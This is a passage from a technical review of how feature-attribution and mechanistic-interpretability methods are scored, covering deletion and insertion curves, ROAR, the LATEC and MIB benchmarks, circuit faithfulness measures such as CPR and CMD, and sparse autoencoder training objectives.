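| Seeds | 78% to 81% over five training runs of the probe |
| Number of tests | 13 layers |
| Null model | 100 networks with random weights; best layer averages 70%, 95th percentile 77% |
| Effect relative to the null | 10 points, 95% interval 5 to 15 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.03 (2 of 100 random networks reached 80% in their best layer) |

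For a circuit, the table should also give its size, the settings tried, the overlap between circuits found on resampled data, and the overlap expected for random circuits of the same size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Most of these additions take little computation even for large models, because shuffling labels and resampling inputs can reuse stored activations without retraining the network.

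## Scoring methods that rate the importance of inputs

A feature attribution map for a typical image classifier contains about 50,000 scores, one for each pixel. To compare two attribution methods, an evaluator has to reduce each map to a single number. One popular approach removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how much the classifier's predictions worsen. Others check which parts of the image the map highlights, how stable it is or how simple it looks. The same attribution method can rank first on one of these measures and near last on another.

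### Deletion and insertion curves

The standard deletion test comes from *RISE* (2018):

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the map.
2. Replace them in that order with a filler such as plain grey, a few percent at a time.
3. After each step, record the network's confidence in its original answer.
4. Plot confidence against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

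deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top fraction t removed) dt

In the deletion test, a small area under the confidence curve is good because it means that confidence fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

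*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognizing the bird. That is exactly right only if confidence stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. Whether a larger or smaller area is better also varies between papers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the language model's prediction flips, so a larger deletion area is better in that test.

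As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator removes a third of the pixels at each step:

| Share removed | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, method's order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

method: (1/3) × (0.9/2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1/2) = 0.47
random: (1/3) × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1/2) = 0.43

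The random order scores better than the method, although it uses no information about the network. The method may have removed a dog's head in one piece, which leaves an otherwise ordinary photograph. Random removal scatters grey patches over the whole picture, producing an image unlike any in the network's training data. The network's confidence may fall for that reason rather than because the important pixels are gone.

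The test therefore assumes that the filler only removes information. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried 11 fillers with more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the filler. They also proved that the problem arises in linear models. For example, if the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5. The best order then starts with b, as integrated gradients would with a baseline of zero. If the filler instead adds equal amounts of random noise to each input, a has three times the effect of b, so the better order starts with a, as the plain gradient would.

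Insertion rankings were steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The test starts with such an image, so it favours maps that quickly restore content resembling the training data. A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content, but this can also fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow, and the network's confidence will not fall. Picard and colleagues propose a filler image that brings the network's last hidden layer close to zero. This better balances removing information and looking natural, but each network needs its own filler image.

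Comparing a method's ordering with a random one still helps, especially with error bars. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) made this comparison for 30 sales series. The attribution order beat random order by 0.217 on deletion (p ≈ 0.00003) and by 0.271 on insertion (p ≈ 0.003). The insertion gap was less certain because it varied more from series to series. Both results held for all five random seeds.

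### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which lets the network adapt to missing pixels. ROAR computes an attribution map for every training and test image and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

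ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 90% of pixels removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, had been removed.

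In ROAR's well-known tests on three datasets of real images, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because retraining produces a different network from the one the map explains, and the new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the network.

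A simplified version of their example has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Suppose a badly trained network looks only at the second pixel. A faithful map marks the second pixel, but the retrained network is still always right after that pixel is removed, because the first pixel gives the label. If a map marks the first pixel regardless of the network, removing that pixel means the retrained network can only guess. This map gets the best possible ROAR score even though it is wrong about the original network, which ignores the first pixel.

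The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, either at random or as one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed, even though neither choice used information about the network. A retrained network can probably fill in scattered pixels from their surroundings, but not one large hole. ROAR therefore favours solid removals, unlike the grey-patch illustration, where scattered removals had the advantage.

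Blurring a map makes its marked regions more solid. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce side effects of this kind, in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of these methods' maps may explain part of their success. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used other metrics in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* and found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad.

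ROAR also requires a lot of computation. The original study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, which would be impractical for a large language model.

### Other kinds of score

Deletion and ROAR use only the order of the pixels. Infidelity also tests the size of the scores, by checking whether they predict how the output changes under random changes to the input:

infidelity = average of (e · a − [f(x) − f(x − e)])²

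Here e is the random change and a is the list of attribution scores. A lower result is better, and the plain gradient gets exactly zero for a linear model. It also tends to do well on other networks when e is small, as in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table.

Some evaluators instead check completeness, which requires the importance scores to add up to the right total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods such as integrated gradients pass this test trivially because they guarantee that total.

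**Localization** scores compare the map with a known region, usually an outline that a person drew around the object. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside:

mass accuracy = (sum of scores inside the region) / (sum of all scores)

Both assume that the network relies on the object. A faithful map for the husky network would highlight snow and score badly. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) also warn that a method can score well by highlighting the centre of every image. Localization is a better test of faithfulness when researchers know which parts of the input the network uses, as with the hand-built networks in XAI-Units.

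**Robustness** scores measure how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. One common version, sensitivity, takes the worst case:

sensitivity = max ‖a(x + e) − a(x)‖, over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

This assumes that the network's computation barely changes within the distance r. If it changes, a faithful map should change too. A method that produces the same map for every image gets a perfect score of zero, so evaluators also need evidence that the map depends on the network, for example from a weight-randomization test.

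**Complexity** scores favour maps that concentrate on a few inputs. One version converts the scores into shares, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|, and calculates their entropy:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A map that marks one pixel scores 0, and a map that marks 100 pixels equally scores log 100, or about 4.6. The score is the same whether the 100 pixels form a square or lie scattered across the picture, although most people would find the square simpler. Klein and colleagues suspect this is why Grad-CAM, which produces smooth patches from a network's late layers, ranked poorly on complexity metrics. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, ranked first on all three complexity metrics for images. But a map can look simple because it leaves out pixels that matter, and LRP's average rank for faithfulness was only 12.5 out of 17.

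### What large comparisons found

Klein and colleagues built LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity. The benchmark covers images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network.

They tested whether the metrics for one quality ranked a method more consistently than random ranks would. For images, this was true in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. Agreement depended heavily on the method. The faithfulness metrics always agreed about expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, but never about occlusion, which slides a blank patch across the image.

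Even metrics that all remove parts of the input in order can conflict. These are the image ranks of two methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

| Metric | Integrated gradients | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 10 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 6 | 1 |
| Insertion | 5 | 4 |
| Deletion | 1 | 6 |
| IROF (removes whole segments) | 6 | 16 |
| ROAD | 12 | 1 |

Pixel flipping and deletion are almost the same procedure, yet integrated gradients ranks tenth on one and first on the other. Across all 11 faithfulness metrics, integrated gradients and LRP attention both have an average rank of 7.5 and a median rank of 6, though LRP attention's ranks come from fewer networks because it works only on transformers.

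*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings of attribution methods carry over to other networks and kinds of images. It compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT scans and microscope images. The three networks were ResNet-50, ViT (an image transformer) and CLIP (trained to match pictures with text). SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT, where Grad-CAM was first. Occlusion was first on CLIP, even though the CLIP and ViT networks had the same basic design and differed mainly in training. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for ImageNet and the worst for CT scans.

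Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures, but the exceptions included Grad-CAM and its relatives. Kowsar and colleagues may have reached different results because they included CLIP and many small, low-resolution medical images. They scored only correctly classified images, so their rankings and advice may not apply to images that a network misclassifies.

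The robustness results from Kowsar and colleagues also show why evaluators should test a method on the network they will use. Occlusion had a sensitivity of 0 on ResNet-50 but 0.467 on ViT. They attribute the zero to occlusion's fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed on ViT, so this can't be the full explanation.

### A classification of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They classify each group by the type of explanation it suits: feature attributions, concepts, examples, simpler substitute models or descriptions in words. Twenty-five of the groups apply to feature attributions. The review also classifies each group by which of seven qualities it measures: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their term for faithfulness), continuity (which covers robustness to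 small changes), consistency or efficiency.

Their third classification is the most useful for planning an evaluation, because it concerns what a metric requires:

| Level | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Examines the explanation and the input | Complexity |
| II | Also observes the network's outputs or activations | Checking whether different outputs get different explanations |
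| III | Changes the input | Deletion, sensitivity |
| IV | Changes the network | ROAR, weight randomization |
| V | Uses special data or networks with a known answer | Localization, hand-built networks |

Levels I to III test an explanation on the network in use. Levels IV and V mostly help researchers compare methods in general, and good results on them may not carry over to a particular application. The review doesn't test how well the metrics work, and it notes that few have a threshold for a good score.

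### Testing the metrics themselves

Without ground truth, researchers can't directly check whether a metric measures faithfulness, but they can check whether it behaves sensibly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which does this by adding noise to the image or to the network's weights. A metric's scores should stay about the same when the noise is too weak to change the prediction, and get worse when it is strong enough to do so.

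MetaQuantus averages four results between 0 and 1:

- under weak noise, whether the scores are statistically similar to the originals;
- under weak noise, whether the metric ranks attribution methods in the same order;
- under strong noise, whether the scores are statistically different;
- under strong noise, how often the scores get worse.

On ImageNet, ten metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.70, with pixel flipping the best and faithfulness correlation the worst. Faithfulness correlation checks whether the total importance score of a random set of pixels predicts the effect of removing them. Under weak noise, it gave a method the same rank only about a third of the time, which is about as often as random ranking would, since the test compared three methods.

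The ideal score of 1 is somewhat misleading. The first result is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a metric whose scores shift slightly at random. Such a metric could score only about 0.88 overall, even if it were otherwise perfect. The strong-noise tests are also questionable, because a good attribution method might explain a damaged network as faithfully as an intact one.

A metric can give consistent results and still be wrong. In tests by Picard and colleagues, the Insertion metric produced stable rankings largely because every filler started the test from an unnatural image. MetaQuantus is therefore more useful for rejecting erratic metrics than for confirming that a metric is good.

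### Choosing metrics for a purpose

The choice of metric should follow from the question that the attribution has to answer. The impossibility theorems already rule out some common methods for questions about how an output responds to changes in an input. For other purposes, these are reasonable starting points:

| Purpose | Score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find what a particular prediction depended on | Deletion, with a filler that resembles real missing data | Try several fillers, and compare with random removals of similar shape |
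| Find which inputs carry information about the label | ROAR | Include random blocks, and report how blurry the maps are |
| Find out whether a network relies on the background | Deletion first, then localization | Do not count a map as wrong because it highlights the background |
| Compare explanations of similar cases | Sensitivity | Include a constant map as a control |
| Give people a short explanation | Complexity | Test whether people find the map simpler |

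When evaluators are unsure which quality matters most, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity. They also recommend using several complementary metrics, each with more than one reasonable setting. Using several metrics is most important when developers have trained a method to do well on a particular metric. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method trained on deletion and insertion, and reports other metrics to show that the gains are not an artefact of the training objective.

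Averaging the resulting ranks can hide differences that matter when choosing a method. Integrated gradients and LRP attention tie on average faithfulness, but integrated gradients is the better choice for someone who cares about deletion, and LRP attention for someone who cares about ROAD. Averaging across different qualities can hide even more. For images, expected gradients did well on faithfulness and robustness but came last on all three complexity metrics.

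An average rank also depends on which metrics the evaluator includes. Kowsar and colleagues average six ranks, two of which come from closely related tests that restore a blurred image, one measuring confidence and the other correctness. Sensitivity is their only robustness metric, so robustness makes up only a sixth of the average. Ranks also discard the size of differences. In their study, infidelity hardly varied between methods while sensitivity varied almost tenfold, but a one-place difference in rank counts the same for both metrics.

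Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of a method's ranks alongside the average, then looking at the individual metrics. If two metrics conflict, the evaluator can change one setting at a time, starting with the filler, to find the cause. If the conflict remains, the evaluator should choose the metric whose assumptions fit the intended use and report both results.

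## Scoring methods that locate mechanisms inside the network

A deletion test removes parts of an image and records how the network's answer changes. Researchers score circuits in much the same way, except that they remove parts of the network. Results used to be hard to compare because each paper chose its own tasks and settings. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, fixes the tasks, models and test inputs. One of its two tracks tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find where a network stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

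### Tasks, models and test inputs

MIB is built around four tasks:

- Mary-and-John sentences
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from a dataset called ARC

Mueller and colleagues chose the Mary-and-John and arithmetic tasks because researchers had already studied them in depth, and added the multiple-choice tasks to include some that researchers had studied less. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a dataset of questions about the country, continent or language of a city.

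MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. The circuit track also includes a fifth network, from InterpBench, whose circuit is known because researchers trained it to implement that circuit.

Each test input comes with a fixed counterfactual input, a similar prompt that usually has a different answer. For the apple sentence, it could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer becomes "John". Because the pairs are fixed, every method is tested on the same interventions. Anyone can train and tune a method on the public data, but the leaderboard scores it on a private test set. The private Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for familiar names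 should do badly. The private test set for the colour questions has only 50 items, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

### From one circuit to a score for a method

MIB measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour with a ratio called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the whole network and C is the circuit, which is tested by giving everything outside it the activations from the counterfactual input. In the empty circuit, ∅, every component gets counterfactual activations. The measure m is the average gap between the score of the right answer to the original input and the score of the right answer to the counterfactual input.

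Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 4 in the whole network, −4 with the empty circuit and 2 with the circuit being tested. Then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the gap between the empty circuit and the whole network.

Most methods produce a ranking of the network's parts, not a single circuit. MIB therefore cuts each ranking at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's edges (the connections that carry one component's output to another). Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing edges, which puts circuits made of components and circuits made of edges on the same scale. Two summaries then cover all the sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

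CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| Share of edges | 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying the width of each interval by the average of its two end values gives:

CPR ≈ 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.05 ≈ 0.93
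CMD ≈ 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. The faithfulness of 1.1 means that half the network scores the right answer higher relative to the wrong one than the whole network does, which can happen when the other half contains components that push the output towards the wrong answer. If that value were 2 instead of 1.1, CPR would improve to 1.33 but CMD would worsen to 0.57. CPR is better for finding the components that help the model do the task, while CMD is better for reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes.

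Both summaries give most of their weight to large circuits. In the example, circuits with more than half the edges account for 57% of the CPR, and those with less than a tenth account for under 5%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness must rise from about 0 with half the edges to 1 with the whole network. The same curve would have a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings on MIB have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

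### How the methods rank components

Activation patching measures exactly how much m falls when one component or edge takes its counterfactual value and nothing else is changed directly. It needs a separate run of the network for every component or edge on every input, which is slow for large models, especially when patching edges.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient:

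score = (h − h′) × ∂m/∂h

Here h is the component's activation on the original input and h′ is its activation on the counterfactual. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between h and h′. Suppose m = min(1, 2h), with h = 1 and h′ = 0. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at h = 1 is 0, so attribution patching gives a score of 0.

Adding integrated gradients gives the correct score in this example, because the average gradient between h′ and h is 1. One version of the method interpolates between the two inputs, and another between the activations.

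Mask learning gives each component a number α between 0 and 1 and blends its two activations, αh + (1 − α)h′. Gradient descent adjusts all the α values together to preserve the right answer, usually with a penalty for keeping too many components. Because it changes many components at once, mask learning can partly account for how they interact.

### The ranking, and a network with a known circuit

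Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching did better with integrated gradients than without. Circuits made of edges scored higher than circuits made of whole components, and a mask-learning method called UGS also did well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the private test set for 11 combinations of model and task. The table averages these scores for methods that rank edges. The last column shows how well each method found the known circuit in the InterpBench network.

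| Method | CMD | CPR | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual activations | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

A CPR of 1.56 and a CMD of 0.07 can't describe the same circuits, because a curve that averages 1.56 must lie at least 0.56 from 1 on average. The two numbers probably come from different rankings of the same edge scores. Ranking by signed score leaves out edges that hurt the right answer, which raises CPR, while ranking by absolute size keeps them, which makes the circuit behave more like the whole network. Comparing published results therefore requires knowing which ranking each paper used.

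The known-circuit score is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5. Methods rank differently on this score than on CMD. Integrated gradients over inputs has the lowest average CMD but is worse than plain attribution patching at finding the known circuit.

Exact edge patching directly measures the effect of each single edge, which these methods only estimate, but it doesn't always find better circuits. Arad and colleagues report its CPR for three combinations of model and task. It beat integrated gradients over inputs on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task (2.30 against 1.85), but did worse on both of Qwen's tasks (1.21 against 1.63, and 0.85 against 1.16).

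### New entries since 2025

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from several existing methods and got the highest CPR on all three combinations they tried. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. This gave low CMDs on most tasks, but 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where simple attribution patching scored 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the network, which matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02) but did badly on Qwen's Mary-and-John task (0.57). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times. Many entries covered only a few models. In 2026 BlackboxNLP added a special track on whether interpretability analyses are reproducible and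 reliable.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the circuit leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. It is a form of mask learning that picks a random circuit size at each training step. It partly patches the components that rank too low to fit, then adjusts the ranking to widen the gap between the two answers. This produces one ranking for all sizes without training a separate mask for each.

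A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer, on average, several times more strongly than the whole network does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote the answer, but they don't accurately describe how strongly the network itself prefers it. Matryoshka attribution also trains on the quantity that CPR measures. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits, so they add a score called compactness, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka attribution came first or close behind integrated gradients on compactness, so its lead isn't only due to overshooting the network's own preference. Its rankings also transferred between related tasks. For example, two attention heads in Llama ranked highly for subtraction, addition and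 sums about months.

### Backup components and damage to other tasks

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows how exact patching can mislead when a network has backup components. Patching GPT-2 small's original name movers on the Mary-and-John task had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers. The researchers then repeated the test while holding various sets of later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate. The originals then had an effect of 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

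Their own method, JuntaLearner, patches groups of components and learns which groups matter. They score it on faithfulness and on two other measures. Kill is the damage to the task from patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone:

kill = (m(N) − m(network with C patched)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Net is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks. If patching a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.5 and 0.1 on two others, its net is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This identifies circuits made of general-purpose components. On Qwen3-1.7B, attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative on three. It selected many of the same heads regardless of the task.

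Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner's default settings scored 0.65 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.48 on net. Exact patching of single heads, ranked by signed score, scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the default settings using scores on the same tasks, so the comparison isn't good evidence that JuntaLearner finds better circuits. Its clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on a large model. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, while exact patching took 97.

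They also compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka attribution on MIB's public test set. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because it overshot, but its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random edge rankings average a CMD of 0.72 on the private test set, so Matryoshka attribution, the leader on CPR, may do no better than chance on CMD. The comparison is rough because the Matryoshka circuits consisted of whole components and came from a different test set.

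### Locating a single variable

In MIB's variable track, the evaluator starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be using. For addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries 1 if the total is at least 10, and adds the tens digits. MIB scores each method by interchange intervention accuracy, the measure researchers use to test causal abstraction.

Suppose the first input is 17 + 25 and the second is 30 + 47. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries 1 and answers 42. In 30 + 47, nothing is carried. If the algorithm takes its carry from 30 + 47 but does everything else with 17 + 25, it answers 32. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, the intervention counts as a success.

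Replacing a layer's whole activation vector is usually too crude, because it transfers everything that the layer represents about 30 + 47. The network might then answer 77. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a small set of directions and replaces only the part of the vector that lies along them:

new vector = P × (second input's vector) + (I − P) × (first input's vector)

Here P keeps only the part along the learned directions and I − P keeps the rest. DAS is supervised, meaning it learns from examples labelled with the expected answer, such as 32. The other main methods learn which entries to replace in an existing description of the vector, where the entries can be neurons, principal components or features from a sparse autoencoder. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in any hidden vector, so these results don't settle whether the MLP neurons that Cammarata studied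 are clean.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) give the published scores alongside a random-direction baseline in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Answer position" is where the correct option appears in the list for a colour question.

| What the intervention replaces | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
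|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

DAS did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders generally did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues found one exception, the continent of a city in Gemma-2. They also found that the performance of autoencoder features varied a lot, sometimes coming close to the best method and sometimes to the worst. Learning features without labels can still work. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that does this by modelling the local geometry of the activations. It beat the existing unsupervised methods on the colour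 questions and RAVEL, and was often competitive with supervised ones.

All the methods scored poorly on the carry in Gemma-2. They may have failed to find it, or the model may add numbers without computing a carry. Interchange accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Different versions of the MIB paper give different arithmetic scores. Muratore and Mathis used the latest scores, which they could reproduce from the released code.

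One team in the variable track of the 2025 competition added nonlinear functions to DAS during training, which raised the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't use it, so Arad and colleagues call for more controls. A simpler, much less flexible version did about equally well, which is mildly reassuring.

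With Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher no longer has to write a full algorithm, only list the possible answers and state how an intervention should change them. The expected answers come from the model itself. With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on the colour questions. For one variable in those questions, they also tested whether the directions still worked with different option labels. When the first input's options had letters and the second's had numbers, the intervention moved the answer to the expected position over 92% of the time. When the first had numbers and the second had letters, it worked less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of numbered questions correctly. The model must therefore also use something outside these directions to answer numbered questions, which a test with only letters would not have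 shown.

### How the evaluator's choices change the verdict

The counterfactual determines which parts of a mechanism patching can detect. In the Mary-and-John task, suppose a head only tracks which names are in the sentence. If the counterfactual swaps the giver from John to Mary, the names stay the same and so does the head's activation, so patching it has no effect. If the counterfactual uses unrelated names, patching the same head could make the answer wrong. Both results are correct, but the first concerns how the network tells the names apart, while the second also covers how it identifies which names are candidates.

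Interchange interventions need input pairs with different carries, to show whether the intervention changes the carry, and pairs with equal carries, to show whether it leaves everything else alone. For example, if the second input is 18 + 36, which also carries 1, the network should still answer 42 to 17 + 25. An intervention that replaces the whole vector may fail this test because the network answers 54. An intervention that does nothing passes every test with equal carries.

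The type of ablation also affects the ranking. Attribution patching had a much lower average CMD with counterfactual activations (0.08) than with average activations (0.19). But MIB also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits, which favors methods that used them to find the circuits. On the network with a known circuit, where the answer key doesn't depend on the ablation, average activations did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). A fair comparison should test each circuit with more than one ablation, including one that no method used in its search.

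The choice of summary score can change which method scores best, even when the circuits and interventions are the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement, where one ranking of components recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while a second recovers nothing until about 1% of the components are included, then overshoots. The second ranking scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better). They propose a circuit recognition score, which counts any faithfulness above 1 as 1 and gives small circuits more weight. The first ranking scores higher on this measure, at 0.76 against 0.59.

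A method's score also depends on which answers count as right. On ARC questions that Gemma-2 got wrong, Muratore and Mathis tested whether an intervention transferred the model's mistaken answer to another question. It did so 86% of the time after training on the model's answers and 72% after training on the correct ones. MIB's own measure scores against correct answers and excludes questions the model gets wrong. On that measure, training on the model's answers did slightly worse than training on the correct ones, at 70.0% against 71.5%. A MIB score alone is therefore not enough to choose a method for studying why a model makes mistakes.

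MIB also scores only how well a method locates a mechanism, not whether a description of what the mechanism does is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such descriptions. It uses InterpBench networks, where researchers know what each component in the circuit does and can check a written explanation against that.

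## Scoring learned features and descriptions in words

Researchers create the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by training a second network, whereas the attention heads in a circuit are already part of the network under study. Descriptions of activations also come from a second network, in this case a language model. Either kind of explanation can score well because of something the second network does, even if it is wrong about the network under study.

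### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder first computes how active each dictionary item is. It multiplies the activation vector x by a set of encoder weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function such as ReLU that turns most of the results into zeros. Each item also has a direction, stored in the decoder weights. Scaling each direction by its item's activity z and adding them all up gives the reconstruction x̂. In its original form, training minimises:

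loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the number of active items more directly. TopK keeps the k most active items for each vector, BatchTopK keeps the most active across a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

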